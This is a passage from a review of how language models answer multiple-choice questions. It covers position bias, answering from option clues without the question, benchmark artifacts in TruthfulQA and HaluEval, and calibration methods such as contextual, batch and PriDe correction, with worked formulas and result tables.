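The evidence on motivation in people is mixed. "Don't know" answers became more common late in a survey, as expected if respondents get tired. But satisficing did not increase over the six waves that Kraemer and colleagues studied, and parents took no more care than other people when rating qualities in children. Cruz and colleagues found less acquiescence on the better of their two panels, which suggests that effort matters, but the panels also contained different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate motivation.

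Researchers can't make a model care more about a survey. When Rupprecht and colleagues told models that a question was very important, some refused to answer more often. What researchers can change is how much text a model writes before it answers. Li and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after the instruction "Let's think step by step". The table shows the placement range on the English questions, in percentage points:

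| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The range narrowed for six of the eight models, stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and widened for DeepSeek-V3.2. When Li and colleagues also gave worked examples, adding reasoning to the examples narrowed the range for every model except GPT-5.2, whose range grew from 2.2 to 8.1 points.

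The claim that models with a built-in reasoning mode are nearly immune to position bias rests on two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became steadier with the mode on, but DeepSeek-V4 was already so steady without it that it had little room to improve.

Buchanan and Foster found the opposite when they told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The position term grew in all four, and in Qwen3 8B it also changed direction. The content term generally became stronger too, so the size of the position term alone doesn't show which one gained more. Dividing it by the weight each model gave to expected return solves this problem. The last two columns show roughly how many percentage points of expected return the favoured position was worth to each model:

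| Model | Position term, no reasoning | Position term, with reasoning | Worth in return, no reasoning | Worth in return, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The influence of position increased relative to that of content in every case. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the models may have been justifying an option they already favoured because of its position. A model that begins by arguing for the first portfolio could turn a slight preference into a firm conclusion, and do the same for the other portfolio when the order is swapped. Testing this would require reading the written reasoning in both orders.

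The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The placement range compares total accuracy across positions, so it can narrow even when nearly as many answers change as before. Hanna and Feng saw the same pattern in RStd when Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering.

The tasks also differ in whether reasoning can uncover a correct answer. It can for an exam question, which strengthens the content term. Because there is no correct choice between a safe portfolio and a profitable one, more reasoning may only produce more arguments for either side. In the equation, reasoning helps when it increases $c$ more than $p$. A useful test would be to give the same small models both kinds of question, with and without reasoning, and count how often they pick the same position in both option orders.

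Reasoning at length also doesn't make up for a lack of ability. The two small models in the law school test reasoned at length before every answer because their developers had trained them to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They still got fewer than two-thirds of the questions right and often changed their answers. Ku turned reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their accuracy by 3.4 and 2.5 points on the larger set of questions, but did not repeat the shuffling test with reasoning off. The test therefore shows that strong reasoning models are steady, but not that reasoning is the cause.

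### A direct comparison with careless respondents

*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) explicitly treats language models like survey respondents who may be satisficing. Li had three Llama 3.1 models classify 816 biomedical papers as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then applied three checks from survey design: shuffling the options under fixed letters, moving each option together with its letter, and asking which categories did not describe the paper.

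The 8-billion-parameter model changed between 10.5 and 25.4 percent of its classifications, depending on the check, while the 405-billion-parameter model changed just over 5 percent on average. Classifications of papers in the rarest category, "interesting hypothesis", generally changed most, regardless of model size. If rare categories are harder to recognise, both results fit satisficing theory, since the weaker model and the harder cases were less stable.

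The instability could also change a scientific conclusion. Li used the classifications to estimate whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings. With the smallest model's original answers, the estimated difference was close to zero and not statistically significant. After one shuffle of the options, it was about five times as large and significant, and after another it was again close to zero.

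However, the comparison doesn't test whether the models were saving effort. Li limited every answer to a single token, so the models couldn't work longer on some papers than on others. Stable answers were not always more careful either. Among the papers that experts labelled an interesting hypothesis, the classifications that changed were sometimes more accurate than those that stayed the same. A model that labels most papers a new finding by default would show this pattern, because its default is stable but wrong for papers in this rare category. The survey checks still help find unreliable answers, whatever their cause.

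### Saved effort, indifference or a fixed preference

At least three explanations predict that position will matter most when the content barely favors one option over another. The model may be saving effort, as satisficing theory proposes for people. It may be using a letter to express no preference. Or it may have a fixed bias toward a letter or position that affects every question but changes the answer only when the content is a weak guide.

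The saved-effort explanation requires that the model could have found a better answer and didn't try. The improvement with step-by-step prompting shows that some models can do better. But when an evaluator demands a one-letter reply, the evaluator has limited the effort, and a person forced to answer instantly wouldn't be satisficing either. If the explanation is right for a model that is free to decide how long to reason, its position-determined answers should follow unusually short reasoning. None of the experiments above checked this. The growth of the position term in the four small models is evidence against the explanation, at least for choices between portfolios.

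Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed the indifference explanation in *Utility Engineering*, while studying whether models have coherent values. They asked models to choose between two outcomes and presented each pair in both orders. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. They concluded that GPT-4o valued $3,000 and the car about equally, and answered "A" to express that indifference.

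Mazeika and colleagues also looked at pairs on which a model had no clear preference across the two option orders. On these pairs, GPT-4o usually leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". For many models, averaging the two orders produced a scale of values that better predicted their other choices. The researchers took this as strong evidence that models choose by position when they are indifferent, since averaging turns "always A" into an even split.

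A fixed preference predicts all of these results. If GPT-4o always slightly prefers "A", that preference will decide the choice at $3,000, where the content is nearly balanced, but will be too weak to matter at $1,000 or $10,000. It will favour the same letter on every close pair. Averaging the two orders will also improve the scale of values, because each option benefits from the preference once.

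The difference matters for how researchers interpret a model's values. With a position term of 0.6 and a content term of 0.3, as before, the model is more likely to answer "A" in both orders. Under the indifference explanation, this would count as an even split. But averaging the model's probabilities over the two orders gives the option with better content about 57 percent, so the model has a weak preference that doesn't show in its most likely answers. If it were using "A" purely as a sign of indifference, the average would be 50 percent.

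A further test by Buchanan and Foster raises a separate difficulty for the idea that the preference has constant strength. They offered the same portfolio as both A and B, so that any difference in probability had to come from position. They scored the results from 0 to 1 as $2/(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ is the size of the difference in log-odds. Qwen3 14B averaged 0.0009, which implies an average difference of at least 7.7, or odds of more than 2,000 to 1 for the favoured position. On the main sample, where the portfolios differed, its position term averaged only 1.4.

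In five of the seven models, the same calculation gives a difference on identical portfolios at least three times the size of the average position term. A constant position preference would be about equally strong in both tests. The comparison is imperfect, because opposite preferences can cancel in the average position term but not in the results for identical portfolios. Models may also respond unusually to a choice between identical options. Even so, the result fits the idea that many models rely much more on position when they detect no difference between the options, which is closer to the indifference explanation. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed no such large increase, so one explanation may not cover every model.

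Extending the money-and-car test could separate the explanations. A researcher would raise the amount of money in small steps from $1,000 to $10,000, present each choice in both orders, and calculate the position term at each step. The researcher would then add a "no preference" option, placing it in each position in the list, and repeat the original choices with different amounts of reasoning.

| Explanation | Position term as the options become closer | Effect of adding "no preference" | Effect of more reasoning |
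|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Grows if close choices take more work | Model may choose it as an easy way out | Position term shrinks |
| Expressed indifference | Peaks where the options are equally good | Model chooses it for the pairs that used to get "A" in both orders | Position term shrinks only if the model forms a preference |
| Fixed preference | Stays the same | Lean between the remaining options persists | Content term may grow, but position term stays the same |

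In this experiment, the researcher has to measure the position term itself, because if they only counted position-determined answers, a stronger content term would look like a weaker position bias. They would also need to repeat each prompt many times for closed models that don't reveal their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each prompt ten times, which is too few to distinguish a strong lean from an extreme one. At log-odds of 3, a model answers "A" about 95 percent of the time, so it would give ten "A" answers in a row roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with almost every time at log-odds of 8.

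## Can a model find the expected answer without seeing the question?

The wording of the options can also give the right answer away. Researchers check for this with an options-only test. They delete the question, ask the model to choose from the options alone, and compare its accuracy with chance, which is 25 percent for four options.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from a school science test. The question, hidden from the model, asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which would also be correct, the model chose the glass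 bottle.

This resembles strong satisficing, since the model answered from a cue in the list and used no chemistry. Students do the same in exams when they only half know the material. But a satisficing respondent sees the question and puts little thought into it, whereas the model in this test never sees the question and can do no better than guess from clues. Some of that guessing also takes knowledge, because a model can rule out an option that would be false whatever the question was, or work out what the question probably was and answer that.

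### What models score on the options alone

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models on MMLU, ARC (a school science test) and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text), but showed them only the answer options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common correct letter. LLaMA-2 70B had the biggest gain, scoring 58.5 percent on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline.

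They tested three explanations:

- **Memorised answers.** They showed each question with the correct answer in all four places, or with no options at all, so that only a model that remembered the letter could succeed. The models barely beat the baseline, and only once. This test would miss a model that remembered the text of the answer but not its letter.
- **Clues in single options.** On ARC and MMLU, models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw the whole list, so they were probably comparing the options.
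- **Guessing the question.** LLaMA wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. The researchers examined 43 cases in which its question was answerable and its choice was correct. In 42 percent of them, its question meant the same as the original.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much information the options contain. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick correct answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen in that training:

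| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

The trained model scored 87 percent on HellaSwag and higher on GoldenSwag, even though other researchers had selected that subset of HellaSwag to reduce such clues. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, using wrong answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models are easier to tell apart.

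These figures show that the options contain clues, but an ordinary model may not use them. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) also found that most models without such training gained less from the options of MMLU-Pro than from those of MMLU, after adjusting for the different chance levels.

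Studies disagree about whether reasoning helps models find the answer when the question is hidden. Balepur and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on three benchmarks with and without reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden. GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC without seeing the questions. Raman and colleagues found a much clearer difference among 27 models. Given only the options, the weakest reasoning model beat the strongest non-reasoning model, and the average gap was 12.6 points. However, both kinds of model wrote out their reasoning in that test, so the gap must come from other differences between them, such as training or general ability.

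Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the models' written explanations. In some, the model used a shallow clue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83 percent of the time when the model chose correctly and 9 percent when it chose wrongly. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determined an answer, and the researchers could not rule out that some of these questions were in the models' training data.

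### TruthfulQA and its clues

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They intended models to answer in their own words, and wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another so that graders would recognise different wordings. A multiple-choice version reused these answers, with one correct option and usually four or five incorrect ones. The original scoring calculated the model's probability for each answer separately, then compared them. Later users often showed the model all the options together, which let it compare the paraphrases.

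Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025) in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, analysed 256 of the questions. One asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. They mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. The third option, drug use, is close to both, which makes the fourth, the loss of innocence in children, the odd one out. Turner calculated how well such rules would do with the question hidden:

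| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 22.4% |
| Rule out options that imply another option, then guess | 57.1% |
| Always choose the odd one out | 73% |
| Use whichever rule leaves fewer options, then guess | 79.6% |

GPT-4 scored 60 percent at its release with the question visible. The 79.6 percent figure comes from labelling the options by hand, and it may be slightly too high because of a logical flaw that Alex Cloud pointed out to Turner. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules instead, the result was 66.6 percent.

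The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). For each question, they picked one wrong answer that expressed the misconception and, where possible, resembled the correct answer in format and length. They also argued that models had not exploited the old version much, since nearly all scored higher on the new one. They would have expected capable models to do better on the old version if its extra options had helped models narrow down the answer.

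That argument rules out heavy use of the clues but not moderate use, because guessing is easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 80 percent on the new two-option version and about 69 percent on the old one, where 22 percent of its guesses would be right. If it chose the odd one out on the old version whenever it didn't know the answer, and was right 73 percent of the time, it would score 89 percent there, and we could detect its use of the clues by comparing the two scores. But if the clues raised the accuracy of its guesses only to 40 percent, it would score 76 percent on the old version, still below its score on the new one.

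The revision removed the paraphrases but left other clues. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a simple statistical classifier to label each answer true or false without the question, based on six features of the answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length and how varied they are. The classifier was right 68.9 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. True answers tended to be slightly longer and more hedged, but negation was the strongest clue. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones.

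That difference arises because the questions are about misconceptions, so "no" is often the right reply. A model that says "no" to everything surprising would score well without knowing the facts, and would appear truthful.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs of answers that contributed most to these clues, leaving 476 of 790 pairs. The classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2 percent, and the ranking of 14 models stayed similar (a correlation of 0.915 with the ranking on the full set). The smaller set may still contain clues that the six features don't capture.

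Other benchmarks have simpler clues, such as answer length. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, Namjoo and colleagues found that false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. According to Turner's post, calling every answer longer than 27 characters false gives 93.3 percent accuracy.

### Why reordering the options doesn't remove the clues

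Length matters much less in the Ukrainian legal exam that *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* used, where always choosing the option with the most words scores only 30.1 percent. Instead, the correct option sounds more like real law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the right phrase without seeing the question.

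The study first tried to filter out such questions. It showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options from all 11,990 questions, in eight random orders each, and dropped every question that Haiku got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4 percent on the 8,128 that remained, which is below chance. Filtering had removed the clues that Haiku used but left many that a stronger model could use. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model not used in the filtering, still got 51.5 percent of those 8,128 questions right from the options alone.

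A high score in one fixed order could also come from position bias. To check for this, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* ran the test described earlier on three models, using 400 of the remaining questions and putting the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content would average 25 percent accuracy across the four positions.

| Model | Gap between best and worst place | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy |
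|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% |

GPT-5.6 had the weakest preference for an answer position and gained the most from the clues. Sonnet had by far the strongest preference, but it also used the clues. Nova Pro preferred some positions over others, and its average was not reliably above chance. Position bias and leaked clues are separate problems, because a model can be affected by either one without being much affected by the other. Three models are too few to show whether the two tend to occur together.

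Averaging over different option orders, the usual treatment for position bias, cancels a model's preference for a position. It doesn't remove clues in the wording of the options, because the wording moves with the option. GPT-5.6 still gets half of these questions right after averaging.

The exam has been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorized it. The study checked this by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wording of wrong options, so the models couldn't work it out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 49.3 percent with the questions hidden, came close to the exact wording on 8.6 percent of questions. It scored no better on those questions than on the others, which suggests memory wasn't the main reason for its score. The study did not report this check for GPT-5.6.

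Options that mean nothing without the question don't have this problem. LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, has four-choice questions whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8 percent when they saw only those options. Replacing the wrong answers in the Ukrainian exam with correct answers to other questions worked less well. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent, so its choices still depended on clues, which now favored wrong answers.

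### Does a model use the question when it has one?

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is given. Srikanth and Rudinger argued this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) for models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, a task in which the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the answer. When they edited the first sentence so that the correct answer changed, the models could change their answers to match. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that models do rely on only part of the input for some tasks and datasets.

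In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built 820 multiple-choice questions in pairs that share the same two options but have different correct answers. For example, both questions in a pair might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer to both, so it can't score above 50 percent. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these pairs as on the original benchmarks (a rank correlation of about 0.9), so none of them owed its rank mainly to clues in the options. But the rankings don't measure how much these clues raise every model's score, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

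Some evidence suggests that models rely more on the options when questions are very hard. In the 2025 tests by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same on SuperGPQA whether or not they saw the question when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores, so it led the models to make more use of the question. Equal scores don't prove that a model ignored the question, because it may have got different items right each time.

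Comparing individual answers is a more direct check. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, propose a score based on how much the question shifts the probabilities a model gives the options. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) pairs each question with the options from another question, so the accuracy of a model that reads the question should fall to chance. A model that stays well above chance must be getting the answer from the options.

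Even a model that reads the question may give some weight to the clues. A researcher could measure this by keeping the question and the facts the same and moving the clue, for instance by making the wrong answer the long, hedged one. Any fall in accuracy would show how much the wording had been helping. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 pairs of this kind, with the false answer worded like a typical true one. Several classifiers trained on TruthfulQA's answers did worse than chance on these pairs. They did not test how language models choose between the answers when they can see the question.

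## How does contextual calibration work, and where does it fail?

Contextual calibration uses an input with no content to estimate a model's preference among answers, then divides that preference out of the probabilities the model gives on real questions. It needs no answer key and only a few extra prompts. The method greatly improved some early models' answers on some tasks but made answers worse on others. On questions about attitudes or safety, it can also remove the behaviour that a researcher wants to measure.

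### Three biases in prompts with examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed the method for few-shot prompts, which include solved examples before the item the model has to answer. They mostly tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In one test, the prompt contained a negative film review and a positive one, both labelled, followed by a new review to classify. The smallest version they tested classified 88.5 percent of the new reviews correctly. When they swapped the order of the two examples, its accuracy fell to 51.3 percent, about the same as guessing.

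They traced this instability to three biases. Majority label bias favours the answer that appears most often among the examples. Recency bias, which concerns the order of the examples rather than the order of the options, favours the answer nearest the end of the prompt and can be stronger than majority label bias. After three positive examples followed by one negative, GPT-3 called nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. Common token bias favours words frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

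The combined effect was usually a simple shift of the model's probabilities towards one answer. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for most reviews, including many negative ones. It could still distinguish positive from negative reviews, and would have classified 94 percent correctly if the cut-off for "Positive" had been a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5.

### The correction

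To find a better cut-off without an answer key, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model with no preference should then give each label 50 percent. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. They divided this preference out of the model's later answers:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,/\,r(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,/\,r(y')}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ for a real item $x$, $r(y)$ is the probability it assigns to $y$ for the content-free input, and $q(y)$ is the corrected probability of $y$. The sum is over all possible answers, so the corrected probabilities add up to 1.

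Suppose a model gives "Positive" 0.7 and "Negative" 0.3 for the content-free input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes to "Negative" because the model gave "Positive" a lower probability with the review than with the content-free input.

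With two answers, the correction just moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. In log-odds, it subtracts a constant, like subtracting the position term $p$ in the earlier equation for swapped options. The log-odds for "Positive" are 0.41 for the review and 0.85 for the content-free input, so the corrected value is −0.44, which favours "Negative".

The table shows some of the results for GPT-3, as percentages of correct answers:

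| Task | Parameters | Examples in prompt | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 175 billion | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 175 billion | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 175 billion | 8 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |
| Film reviews | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

Zhao and colleagues summarised the gains as up to 30 percentage points, although the second row shows a gain of nearly 38. The correction helped most where the uncorrected model did badly, and did little for a large model given eight examples.

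The choice of content-free input also mattered. In one test on news topics, accuracy rose from 48.5 percent to 57.3 percent with "abc" and to 64.5 percent with "N/A". Averaging the probabilities from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string raised it to 66.5 percent, and this became the paper's standard method. Every input tested improved accuracy, but the differences suggest that some are not as free of content as they look.

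### What the later methods change

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes several calibration methods as variations on one rule. With two answers, each method chooses the first if its log-odds exceed a reference point. The methods set that point differently, which corresponds to using different values of $r(y)$ in the formula above.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, took the reference from the vocabulary of the task. They had GPT-J, an early open model, classify tweets as "hate" or "neutral". Given random English words, GPT-J had no preference. Given random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, a lean that "N/A" can't reveal. Their method, domain-context calibration, draws words at random from the test items until it has a text of average length. It repeats this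 20 times and averages the model's probabilities:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} p(y \mid \text{random text}_j)$$

With a reference of 0.95, a tweet that GPT-J gives a 0.90 probability of being hateful becomes neutral, because 0.90/0.95 is less than 0.10/0.05. On three sets of tweets with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 56.0 without correction, 30.9 with the original method and 65.9 with the new one. The words still carry some content, though. Nearly half of the tweets were hateful, so a careful person shown a jumble of their words might also suspect hate.

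Batch calibration dispenses with artificial inputs. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, averaged the model's probabilities over $M$ real test items:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i)$$

Batch calibration divides the probability of each answer by its average over a batch of test items. It takes no extra prompts, because the model has to answer those items anyway, and about ten items were enough for good results. But it treats any lean in the average as bias, even when one answer is correct more often. Suppose 85 percent of a batch of emails are ordinary and the rest are spam, and an unbiased model gives average probabilities of 0.85 to "ordinary" and 0.15 to "spam". For one email, it gives "ordinary" 0.75 and "spam" 0.25. Dividing by the averages gives 0.88 and 1.67, so the correction labels the email spam with a probability of 65 percent. *Label Collapse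 in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* accordingly uses batch calibration to locate bias, not as a fix to deploy.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoid the problem by averaging the model's log probabilities over a balanced set of about 100 questions, in which each answer is correct equally often. They then subtract these averages from the model's log probabilities on the remaining questions. Balancing the set requires knowing the correct answers to those 100 questions.

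### PriDe: estimating a letter prior by rotation

These methods came mainly from tasks where the answer is a word such as "Positive". For multiple-choice questions, Zheng and colleagues devised PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", which rotates the options of a few questions to estimate the letter prior. For a question with $K$ options, the prior for letter $d$ is

$$r(d) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \log p(d \mid \text{rotation } s)\right)$$

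where $Z$ rescales the values to add up to 1. Averaging the logarithms works because every option visits every letter once. Under the assumption that letter and content act independently, the content adds the same total to each letter, and rescaling removes it. What remains is the letter prior, including any preference for the letter's place.

On a question with two options, a model might give "A" a probability of 0.8 in the original order and 0.6 after the options are swapped. It answers "A" both times, which means it chooses a different option in each order. Averaging the logarithms of each label's two probabilities and converting back gives 0.69 for A and 0.28 for B, which rescale to a prior of 0.71 and 0.29. Dividing the original probabilities by this prior and rescaling gives the option that started at A a probability of 0.62. The same calculation after the swap also gives that option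 0.62, now at B, so the model chooses it in both orders.

Rotating the options in every question would remove the need for a separate correction, but it multiplies the number of prompts. PriDe therefore rotates them in only a small share of the questions, typically 5 percent, averages the priors from those questions and uses that average to correct the rest. On 100 four-option questions, this takes 115 prompts instead of 400. The model had given most of the answers that PriDe changed with low confidence, and the new answer was usually its second choice.

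Ok and colleagues checked whether the prior that PriDe estimates describes a real preference for certain letters. Dividing out the prior spread the answers to flipping questions more evenly across the letters, while dividing out the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters made the spread less even. PriDe therefore does find the letters that a model favours.

### Answers of different lengths

The original method also has trouble with answers longer than one token. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a one-token label at 0.3 beats a three-token label whose tokens each get 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is only 0.216. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, take the $n$th root of the probability of a label with $n$ tokens, which gives an average per token, and only then calibrate:

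$$q(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/n}}{r(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the same length-adjusted probability for content-free inputs.

Taking the root alone still favours labels with predictable endings. After "Business &", a model is almost certain to continue with "Finance". Suppose that for a text about medicine it gives "Health" a probability of 0.20, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The cube root of their product is 0.43, so the wrong label scores higher. Dividing each label's score by its score for an empty input can correct this. If the empty-input scores are 0.43 for "Business & Finance" and 0.05 for "Health", the ratios are 1 and 4, and "Health" is chosen.

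Across eight classification tests with five examples in the prompt, this raised the average F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 54.2 to 63.5. Contextual calibration applied to whole labels without the root scored 15.4, and 0.1 on a set of bank customers' queries with 77 possible labels. The content-free probability of a long label is tiny, and dividing by it gives long labels the highest scores whatever the text is about. The new method did lower the score on news topics, from 83.8 to 78.0. On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers compared the full text of each option without showing the model a list, adding calibration to the length adjustment raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 47.2 to 51.9.

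### When "N/A" means something

Many tasks give a model two texts and ask how they relate. One of them, QNLI, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If a researcher replaces both with "N/A", the texts match exactly, and the model may take the match as a reason to say yes. Zhou and colleagues found this lean towards "entailment", the answer that says the texts are related. The correction then penalises that answer on real items too. These are their results for the small version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, with one example per class in the prompt:

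| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (one text) | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| QNLI (two texts) | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
| CommitmentBank (two texts) | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |

Random words from the task did not solve the problem, perhaps because accidental relations between them affected the model's output. But the original method can still work on tasks with two texts. On the large version of PaLM 2, contextual calibration raised accuracy on QNLI from 64.7 to 69.7 percent. Bhatt and Ivanova found that it added 11.7 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on another entailment test, more than batch calibration or their own method did. The effect of "N/A" on a model's output seems to depend on the model and the prompt as well as on the task.

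Contextual calibration also lowered accuracy on questions with lettered options. Across the four subject groups of MMLU, the base model lost 9.5 to 14.0 points, while the version trained to follow instructions lost at most 1.7. Bhatt and Ivanova measured bias as the distance between the model's letter choices and an even split, where 0.75 would mean that it always chose the same letter. On humanities questions, the base model's bias rose from 0.125 to 0.534. The letters it favored on an empty question were evidently a poor guide to the ones it favored on real questions. Neither batch calibration nor RBCorr changed either model's MMLU accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

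Even "N/A" can carry sentiment. On sentiment tasks, Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" systematically biased it towards "positive", as would happen if the model treated "N/A" as a mildly negative review. Calibrating with one random English word worked better on average.

### One correction for every question

All these methods estimate a preference once and apply it to many questions. If the preference changes from question to question, the average can be wrong for each of them. Suppose that, before the options' content has any effect, a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.8 on one two-option question and 0.2 on another. The average prior is 0.5 for each letter, so dividing by it removes none of the bias on either question.

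This may be why PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged in the tests by Ok and colleagues, even though it spread the changing answers more evenly. In the theory behind PriDe, dividing out each question's own prior would make the model choose the same answer in every rotation. Ok and colleagues did not separate this cause from errors in estimating the prior or from other ways models depart from the theory. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the same dilemma for few-shot prompts, where estimating a prior for each item takes too much computation and ignoring the differences gives worse results.

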